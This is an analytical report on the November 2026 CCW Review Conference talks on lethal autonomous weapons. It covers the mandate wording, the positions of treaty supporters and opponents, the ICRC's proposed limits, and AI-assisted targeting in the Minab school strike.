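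The rolling text kept its outline but lost some of its content. At the same meeting, Austria said that "a few delegations" had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) identifies these as the American and Russian delegations and says they deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. Løvold openly favours binding rules, but Austria, which had just joined the consensus, made a complaint that supports the substance of his account.

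The language on predictability shows the effect of this kind of bargaining. In den Bosch said that the risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use of the weapon and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, which keeps much of the idea of predictability. He did not mention traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon attacked a particular target. An investigator would need that more than anything else on the list.

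The report ends by recommending that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group would continue. Neither recommendation settles the main question. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". That somewhat overstates the achievement, but the group had never before produced such a detailed text with every party's consent.

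In their replies, the delegations still disagreed widely about what to do with it. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol and said that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Russia welcomed the report and called the CCW the best possible platform, but wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain and China asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say that it had to lead to a treaty.

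### Rival proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious proposal in October. Under it, the expert group would negotiate for twenty-five days in 2027, in three sessions, and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven countries wanted the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, and did not propose any particular prohibition.

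On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons at the Review Conference, released his own draft mandate. It also provided for a protocol, but by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years. The total of thirty days was only five more than the seven states wanted. The proposals differed far more in how long delegations would have to consult their capitals between sessions and how long opponents would have to delay the talks.

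The United States and Russia did not want to negotiate a protocol on either timetable. Løvold reports that both had already said they preferred discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. A week after Schialer's draft appeared, they were among the five states that voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

### The dispute over the agenda

For a while it was doubtful whether the conference would discuss any of these proposals. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings under the CCW's existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would let observer organizations speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would have to stop.

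Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. But the conditions would have applied equally to the Red Cross and campaign groups. Ireland, which then held the EU Council presidency, called them "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany objected that one delegation would be taking over the conference president's powers. Britain and the United States also opposed Russia on this point, although the United States and Russia are the two main opponents of a treaty.

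The dispute continued at the Review Conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, Monday 16 November, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the argument over observers' rights had disrupted the proceedings. Delegations took up the mandate later in the week and did the decisive drafting in private.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

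A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal in the first half of the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates the support, because according to JURIST the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. Opponents were still heavily outnumbered, but this made no difference to the procedure.

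*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording as it changed on the meeting-room screen.

| When | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Schialer's proposal |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The task and the result were both in dispute |
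| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A new and undefined kind of text |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" | The result might be only partly binding |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No commitment that any part would bind |
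| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

The term "framework protocol" seems to have confused almost everyone. The CCW is already a framework whose protocols contain the specific rules, so it was unclear what a framework protocol would do. Delegations were also arguing about the purpose of the new text. By Thursday, it appeared from the draft that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This was a large concession on substance, because a protocol that only codified existing law would leave armies free to do whatever they may lawfully do now.

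Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions during the last night, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. By two in the morning they had given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic.

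Accounts differ on who was responsible. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blames opposition from big arms producers, naming the United States, Russia and Israel. The summary of the Associated Press story mentions only Russia's opposition. These accounts can both be right, because American delegates had helped to weaken the September report and argued for voluntary norms during the week, but as far as anyone has reported, only Russia made the objections that led to the removal of the last few words. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version, because it never had to take a position on it.

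The session ended just before five on Saturday morning, 21 November.

### What the parties adopted

The Group of Governmental Experts has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to JURIST, the group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide once the drafting is finished.

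Under the November 2026 mandate, the group is to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2021 it was to "elaborate" possible measures, and in 2023 to "formulate" elements of an instrument. The verb is the same as in 2021, but the required output has moved closer to a complete instrument with each mandate. The group must now write whole provisions, whereas elements could have remained a list of points. All three mandates require consensus, and none settles whether the result will be binding.

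The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the fight over it suggests, because governments also draft treaties under mandates to "elaborate" them. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. But that committee's mandate included the word "convention" from the start. The Geneva mandate has no equivalent word, so losing "protocol" was the more serious defeat for supporters of a treaty.

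A single party can still stop the process at several points. It can hold up a session by rejecting the agenda, as Russia did in November. It can also object to a provision in the text, to the group's recommendation on legal form, or to the adoption of a protocol when the parties meet to decide. Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

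Supporters of a treaty could also refuse to accept voluntary guidelines as the final result, much as other states rejected the weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. Their threat is less effective, though, because if the talks produce nothing, they get no new rules and the existing law of armed conflict continues to apply, which Russia maintains is sufficient.

### Two readings of the result

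Julien Thöni, the ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) described the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement.

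During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Afterwards it said it regretted that they had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement".

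The Swiss and the Red Cross largely agree on the facts but judge the mandate by different standards. The Swiss compare it with earlier mandates, and it is an advance on those because the group had never before been asked to draft an instrument. The Red Cross compares it with what a majority of the parties had been ready to accept on Wednesday, and that majority lost nearly everything except the timetable. The Swiss, who held the presidency, also had an interest in presenting the conference as a success. Still, the alternative that morning was probably no mandate at all, because the previous one had expired and any party could have blocked a new one.

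Russia and the United States kept their veto and avoided any commitment to a binding text, which were surely their main aims. But Løvold's conclusion that they "got what they had sought" is too strong. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions and now has to take part in drafting or be seen refusing to. The United States had wanted a voluntary text, but the text's legal form is still undecided.

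## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty did not get the mandate they wanted in November 2026, but they can make the same case again at every session in 2027 and 2028. The seven countries that had proposed a one-year mandate, including Austria and Brazil, led the push for a protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments at the conference agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. All seven had also joined a working paper on the expert group's work that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan.

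Supporters do not all want the same treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and asked for a global ban, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported. But in August 2026 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which would leave some of these weapons legal.

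Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for, among other measures, a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, which it says states have not addressed in the Geneva draft. If consensus failed, the campaign suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, at least 65, can have the Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference. At the time, 66 parties had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, apparently just enough, but some of them would probably hesitate to call a conference over Russian and American objections.

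### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC has urged states to agree on limits since 2015, and in 2021 it proposed binding rules. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" and those "designed or used to apply force against persons", and it would restrict all others. The table sets out the current version of the proposal, from the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), with examples.

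| Subject | Proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibit | A swarm that goes on learning after launch |
| Weapons against people | Prohibit | A drone that searches for soldiers |
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature | A warship or a radar, but not a house that troops have occupied |
| Time and area | Limit both | One hour over a set patch of sea |
| Scale | Limit the number of attacks | A launcher that stops after a fixed number of shots |
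| Surroundings | Only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Open desert, but not a town |
| Supervision | As far as feasible, a person can watch, intervene and switch the weapon off | Where this is not feasible, a weapon that destroys or disables itself |

The ICRC now presents its limits on targets and surroundings as requirements, whereas in 2021 it offered them as examples of what a treaty might contain. Taken literally, the rule on surroundings would stop Israel from using Iron Dome to defend a city, because there are always civilians below. The ICRC probably doesn't intend this, since it cites supervised defences against incoming missiles as an example of how armies already limit their use of autonomy. Drafters would still need to add an exception or narrow the wording.

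The ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to apply to machine learning. The ICRC's reasoning is strongest for weapons that change their behaviour after launch, because nobody can test the new behaviour beforehand. But its examples of weapons likely to be unpredictable include "those which incorporate machine learning", not only those that change after launch. Engineers could train a drone to recognize tanks, freeze the software and test it thoroughly, at least in surroundings like the ones it would fight in. Whether the drone would be legal depends on whether its effects could be "sufficiently" predicted, which the ICRC explains only as "a reasonable degree of certainty".

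### Judging a strike in advance

The ICRC's main legal argument has four steps:

1. The rules on attacks bind people. Someone has to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and the answer depends on the circumstances.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or the moment. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle.
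3. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.
4. Nobody can do this unless the possible outcomes are few, which requires strict limits on targets, time, area and surroundings.

The ICRC holds that a person, not the machine, always makes the decision to attack and remains accountable for it. But that person has to decide before knowing the facts that determine whether the strike is lawful.

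The difficulty is greatest when the targets are people. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, but a soldier gains protection at the moment of surrendering or becoming too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to account for these distinctions in a target profile programmed in advance. It also objects on ethical grounds, and one of its experts described the problem as reducing human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Sensors that were good at recognizing surrender would weaken the legal argument but not the ethical one.

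Opponents of a treaty can argue that if existing law already leads to these limits, states only need to obey it. The ICRC concedes that a rigorous Article 36 review should already impose many of them, but replies that governments disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules and that a treaty would give them a common understanding. This is a good reply, considering how few states are known to review their weapons at all. It is weaker for the ban on targeting people, which would also outlaw uses that a careful commander might defend as lawful today, such as an attack on a trench line far from any civilians. Supporters of that ban also need the ethical objection.

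### Responsibility, escalation and spread

Guterres and Spoljaric warn of a world in which responsibility for errors and breaches "becomes harder to establish". A war crimes conviction generally requires proof of what the accused knew or intended. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have relied on the legal reviewer, the reviewer on test results, and the engineers on the army's account of how it would use the weapon. Each of them may have acted reasonably even if the weapon killed civilians.

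The state remains responsible for what its forces do, so the accountability gap concerns individuals. A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring commanders to understand a weapon's likely effects before using it. A commander who failed to do so would then be at fault for that failure. Investigators would also need traceability, which seems to have dropped out of the Geneva text in September 2026.

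The argument about escalation rests on speed. If two hostile forces let machines respond to each other, a sensor error could lead one side to open fire and the other to fire back before any officer understood what was happening. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* adds that the faster the systems work, the harder it is for people to detect errors. It cites a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The accident shows how little time people may have to react, but it is weak evidence about escalation because no enemy was there to shoot back.

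The ICRC's proposal also does less to prevent escalation than to prevent civilian harm. A weapon that attacked only warships, for one hour in a stretch of sea with no civilians, could meet all the proposal's restrictions and still start a war. Human supervision would help, but the ICRC asks for it only as far as feasible, and someone supervising a defence against fast missiles has a few seconds at most to intervene.

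Supporters also expect autonomous weapons to spread. Many drones are cheap, and targeting software costs almost nothing to copy. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) predicts that armed groups and criminals will use the weapons too. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in November 2026 that they could soon become widely accessible. Deen also reports drone attacks in Sudan that killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, in one weekend. He does not report that those drones were autonomous, but the attacks show what armed forces and militias in a poor country can already do with drones.

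An armed group cannot join a treaty between states and may not care about one. A treaty would have to affect armed groups indirectly, by reducing the number of weapons that states make, lose or pass on. It would therefore need a rule on transfers, which the ICRC's list of prohibitions and restrictions does not include. The ICRC notes that the Arms Trade Treaty and similar agreements already cover trade in autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and several other large exporters are not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty.

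### The precedent of blinding lasers

The last argument is that states should act before armies depend on the weapons. The ICRC says that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared despite a ban because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. It regards bans on weapons that nobody has yet used as the most successful, and its main example is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

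Parties to that protocol may not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transfer them to anyone. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined: China and France in 1998, Britain and Russia in 1999, and the United States in 2009. The ICRC argues that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons.

Blinding laser weapons were nevertheless close to deployment. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The Pentagon was developing laser weapons that could damage eyesight until it renounced deliberate blinding that September, a month before governments adopted the protocol. Governments agreed quickly partly because they were appalled by the prospect of thousands of permanently blind veterans, and partly because their armies lost little. The protocol still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide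 bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone, and it does not prohibit making blinding weapons.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than blinding lasers, most obviously because armies already have them. In its appeal for early action, the ICRC says that autonomous weapons "are here – and spreading fast", and it counts mines and some loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, among those already in use. Autonomy also has more military value than blinding people did. A drone that selects its own target can keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link, which matters a great deal in a war like Ukraine's. In a July 2025 memorandum that Deen quotes, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that drones accounted for most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. Finally, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to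 many existing weapons through software, whereas a blinding laser is a particular device.

The comparison with the laser protocol works better for weapons that target people. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote in August that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans, so in their view it had not yet happened. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also leave armies free to attack equipment, as the laser protocol does. But a drone that can find a truck may need only different software to find the driver, and Stop Killer Robots says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Any time left to act before such weapons become common is probably short.

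### The strike on the school in Minab

Much of the AI in current wars proposes targets to people, and the treaty that supporters want would not cover it. In the deadliest known case, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

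*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That averages one target every minute and a half, though many people were presumably working in parallel and may have prepared some of the targets beforehand. Shortly after the war began, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how the military was using the system.

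Accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike differ:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes.
- Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that overstates it, since AI was one cause among several.
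- David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (September 2026) reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have recommended the school because old data marked the site as military, and an officer could then have approved the recommendation without checking it properly. In that case, the software would have worked as designed and a person would have made the decision. Former officials told O'Connor that in the war generally, the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and people may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so it is still unknown how long anyone examined the recommendation.

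A Tomahawk flying to a place that an officer has approved is not an autonomous weapon under either the UN's description or the ICRC's. The ICRC also explicitly excludes decision-support systems from its proposal, so the treaty it proposes would not have applied to the Minab strike. Stop Killer Robots is therefore somewhat misleading when it cites civilian harm from military AI in Iran and Gaza while arguing for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

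Treaty supporters have answered this objection mostly by asking for additional rules. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for governments to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. Human Rights Watch made the proposal jointly with Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded. The UN meeting on military AI in June 2026 was the natural place to discuss such rules, and experts there described Maven's use in Iran, but Klare reports that the United States did not attend.

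Some campaigners also see the same failure of human control in autonomous weapons and targeting software. Peter Asaro, the vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, asked in an AFP report carried by Malay Mail (2026) how far people were really reviewing the target lists that software can produce so quickly. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports a coalition's warning that keeping a "human in the loop" could become a means of "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed. If that is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons has to define human control, including enough time and information to reject a target. A good standard might later be used for targeting software too, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not make it binding there.

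Opponents of a treaty can also cite Minab. The UN mission was able to call the strike a possible war crime because existing law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets. The problem so far has been the lack of a published investigation, and new rules on weapons would not by themselves produce one.

Campaigners also use the Minab school strike to dispute the claim that AI makes war more precise. Amnesty International USA published a joint statement arguing that AI has made warfare more violent and destructive in practice, and the ICRC says that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically advanced wars. Neither can show how many civilians would have died in the same wars without AI. The American military drew nearly the opposite lesson from Minab to the one Human Rights Watch drew. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following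 Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), the command responsible for the Middle East tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to check its intelligence.

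## The case for existing law and voluntary rules: the United States and Russia

The United States and Russia voted against all three of the General Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI, and a year later they were the main opponents in Geneva of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both say that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. But the United States wants to add voluntary rules and national policy to that law, while Russia rejects the Western voluntary texts almost as firmly as it rejects a treaty.

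### The American argument

The United States explained its position in November 2023, when it still supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the US delegate said that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". In the US view, states first had to clarify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and develop measures to implement it. The United States had already submitted draft articles for this purpose with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

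This is an argument for delay. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements that cover much of the same ground, so by the 2023 reasoning much of the preparatory work was done. JURIST reported that the United States still favoured voluntary norms at the Review Conference two months later, which suggests that timing was never its only objection.

The draft articles have also attracted few supporters. In its *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the United States welcomed Czechia as the latest endorser, alongside ten other states. By then, 42 countries considered the chair's rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

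Another American concern is that a treaty would fix a definition while the technology kept changing. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a definition should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If armies come to fight that way, a treaty written around individual weapons could soon be out of date. States can amend treaties, but slowly. CCW parties took almost sixteen years to tighten their 1980 rules on mines. The concern is therefore reasonable, though drafters could address it with a broad definition and regular reviews.

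### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American delegates can point to a detailed national policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers fully autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons select their own targets, but an operator can stop them.

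The Pentagon requires realistic testing of all autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of them twice, before development and again before the military fields them. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the procedures also keep the weapons within geographical limits and ensure that operators can stop using them.

The Pentagon's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. For example, a ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to react, while an officer planning a raid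 may have days.

But this flexibility leaves some cases unclear. Just Security describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. That determines whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous, and so whether it needed the senior officials' approval.

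The directive restricts how the Pentagon develops and uses weapons but bans none of them, as a Pentagon official said when the revised version came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive allows waivers and does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes. Even so, few governments have published anything as specific, and American forces seem to have been fairly cautious. Just Security found no reports that they had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

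The directive's main weakness as a substitute for a treaty is that the government can rewrite it at will. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Gallego worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The yearly reviews will help the policy keep up with the technology, but they give other states less reason to rely on it.

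Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's journal, describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the existing review process into law and require that people can supervise and stop a weapon. It would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. This requirement is close to the traceability that seems to have dropped out of the Geneva text in September, so senators of both parties evidently accept some of what treaty supporters want. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

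### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The Biden administration, which wrote the Political Declaration in 2023, thought it was too early for a treaty. The Trump administration objects to the UN having any authority over the subject. Explaining its vote on the 2025 military AI resolution, it called attempts to determine the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would stifle innovation.

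Two weeks before that vote, the same administration had called the UN expert group in Geneva the best forum for multilateral work on autonomous weapons. The United States can block any text in that group, but it has only one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. The Biden administration also preferred Geneva and opposed a parallel process in New York, though in 2024 it voted for the resolution that set up talks there.

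US domestic military policy has changed more than the American position in Geneva. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive measures. Hegseth's order applies the American argument about existing law to procurement, since it implies that the law is sufficient and suppliers should not add limits of their own.

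The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, midway through the two years set aside for drafting in Geneva. Many unmanned weapons still have an operator choosing the targets, so the command does not by itself show that the United States will give up human control. But it gives the Pentagon a large new interest in avoiding rules that would limit its choices.

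A later administration might support UN resolutions again, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024. Persuading it to accept a binding treaty would be harder, because the Biden administration did not accept one either.

### The Russian argument

Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and does not need to be updated or adapted for them. It opposed any binding instrument or moratorium and offered only to discuss, in the Geneva expert group, how states should apply the existing rules. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeated these positions and added an objection to "artificial deadlines".

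Russia also disputes campaigners' grounds for a ban. Campaigners often appeal to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from the Martens clause, which protects people in war in cases that no treaty covers and is named after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference in 1899. Russia said in 2023 that these principles could not be the "absolute and sole condition" for restricting a weapon, and that states must also consider their legitimate defence interests.

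Russia argued in a 2024 working paper, which it cited again at the Review Conference, that the expert group had to balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests by consensus, as JURIST reported. Armies accept limits more readily when their governments helped to write them, and every treaty on weapons involves some balance of this kind. But Russia has not explained how much military value would outweigh a given amount of civilian harm. Under consensus, any government that thinks the balance is wrong can block the text.

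Russia calls the expert group "the only and best forum" because all the key states working on these weapons take part in it. That is a good reason to hold the talks there. But Russia also opposes adopting binding rules in that forum, so a government that accepted both positions would have to give up on a treaty.

Russia and the United States disagree on voluntary rules. The UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records Russia's complaint that the military AI resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use. Russia said that criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" are not found in humanitarian law, and it objected to the resolution's support for the REAIM summits. The United States built its Political Declaration around responsible use and still recommended "responsible development and use" in October 2025. Both countries voted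 against the resolution, Russia because it considered the text too Western and the United States because it feared the resolution would lead to UN control over American forces.

### Israel and other states

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel argues that existing law is sufficient. It warns against confusing the rules of humanitarian law with ideas that may help in applying them, such as control, predictability and reliability. It says that no rule requires "human control" over a weapon and that such control "is not an end in and of itself". Israel also argues that judging a weapon's legality requires considering not just its capabilities but also where an army means to use it and what people contribute to the decision.

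Israel is right that Additional Protocol I does not mention human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross infers the need for it from the duties the law places on people who plan attacks. But Israel's point also supports the case for new law. If existing law does not require human control, governments that want such a requirement will have to create one.

Israel has practical reasons for caution too, since it already relies on Iron Dome. It argues that states should proceed slowly because expectations of the technology may change.

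Other states share much of this preference for existing law and for Geneva but do not vote against every UN resolution. India opposed the 2023 resolution but supported the 2025 one. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but still asked for a balance between military necessity and humanitarian aims. None of the six states that had submitted the draft articles with the United States joined it in voting no, though Poland abstained.

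Iran abstained on the 2025 military AI resolution partly because, its delegate said, it would be premature to claim that humanitarian law fully applies to AI. This contradicts Russia's position. The delegate also said that a few countries must not monopolize the technology. Belarus, which votes with Russia on autonomous weapons, abstained too and complained that the text lacked clear definitions.

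### Whether states apply the existing law

Russia says states should address concerns about autonomous weapons by implementing their existing obligations fully and in good faith. For a new weapon, this should begin with a legal review. Fewer than twenty states are known to conduct such reviews, though some others may do so secretly. A government that relies on existing law to control these weapons should be able to explain how it knows that other armies apply it. Neither Russia nor the United States has done so in its explanations of vote.

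The two governments could reply that a state which ignores its present duties would ignore a treaty too. This is partly true, but a treaty would still make some duties clearer. The existing rule against attacks that would cause excessive harm leaves a great deal to the attacker's judgement. If a treaty barred leaving a weapon active for more than an hour, a legal adviser could cite that limit when objecting to a two-hour mission.

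### Missile defence

A broad ban on autonomous weapons could also prohibit defences that navies have used for decades and that no government with warships is likely to give up. The American Phalanx gun, for instance, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to respond.

A treaty exemption for such weapons would not be hard to write, because it could use wording similar to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive does not require senior officials to approve certain supervised weapons if they attack objects, not people, and defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attacks. A drone that flew out to search for enemy soldiers would not meet these conditions, even if its owner called it defensive.

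Exempted weapons would still need rules. During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that its system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. The battery's crew could have held fire but had little time to question the classification. The need for missile defence is therefore a poor reason to go without a treaty, though it does mean that one should be written carefully.

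### Whether autonomy reduces civilian harm

Both governments say autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States described munitions that disable themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated targeting, and machines that do not need to fire at once in self-defence. Russia argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators by making errors less likely.

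The American mechanisms are plausible, but most of them do not depend on a weapon choosing its own targets. Better estimates of harm come from decision-support software, which the treaty under discussion would not restrict. A munition can disable itself after a person has selected its target. A remotely controlled drone can wait before firing because its operator is not in danger. Of these mechanisms, only automated targeting needs the kind of autonomy that the treaty's supporters want to limit.

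Evidence on automated targeting is scarce. Russia cited presentations in the expert group that, it said, "convincingly showed" the value of such weapons for defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines, but it gave no figures on civilian deaths. A weapon can also carry out its task efficiently and still kill civilians. The missiles that struck the school in Minab in February 2026 seem to have hit the place where an officer had sent them, and the error was in choosing that place.

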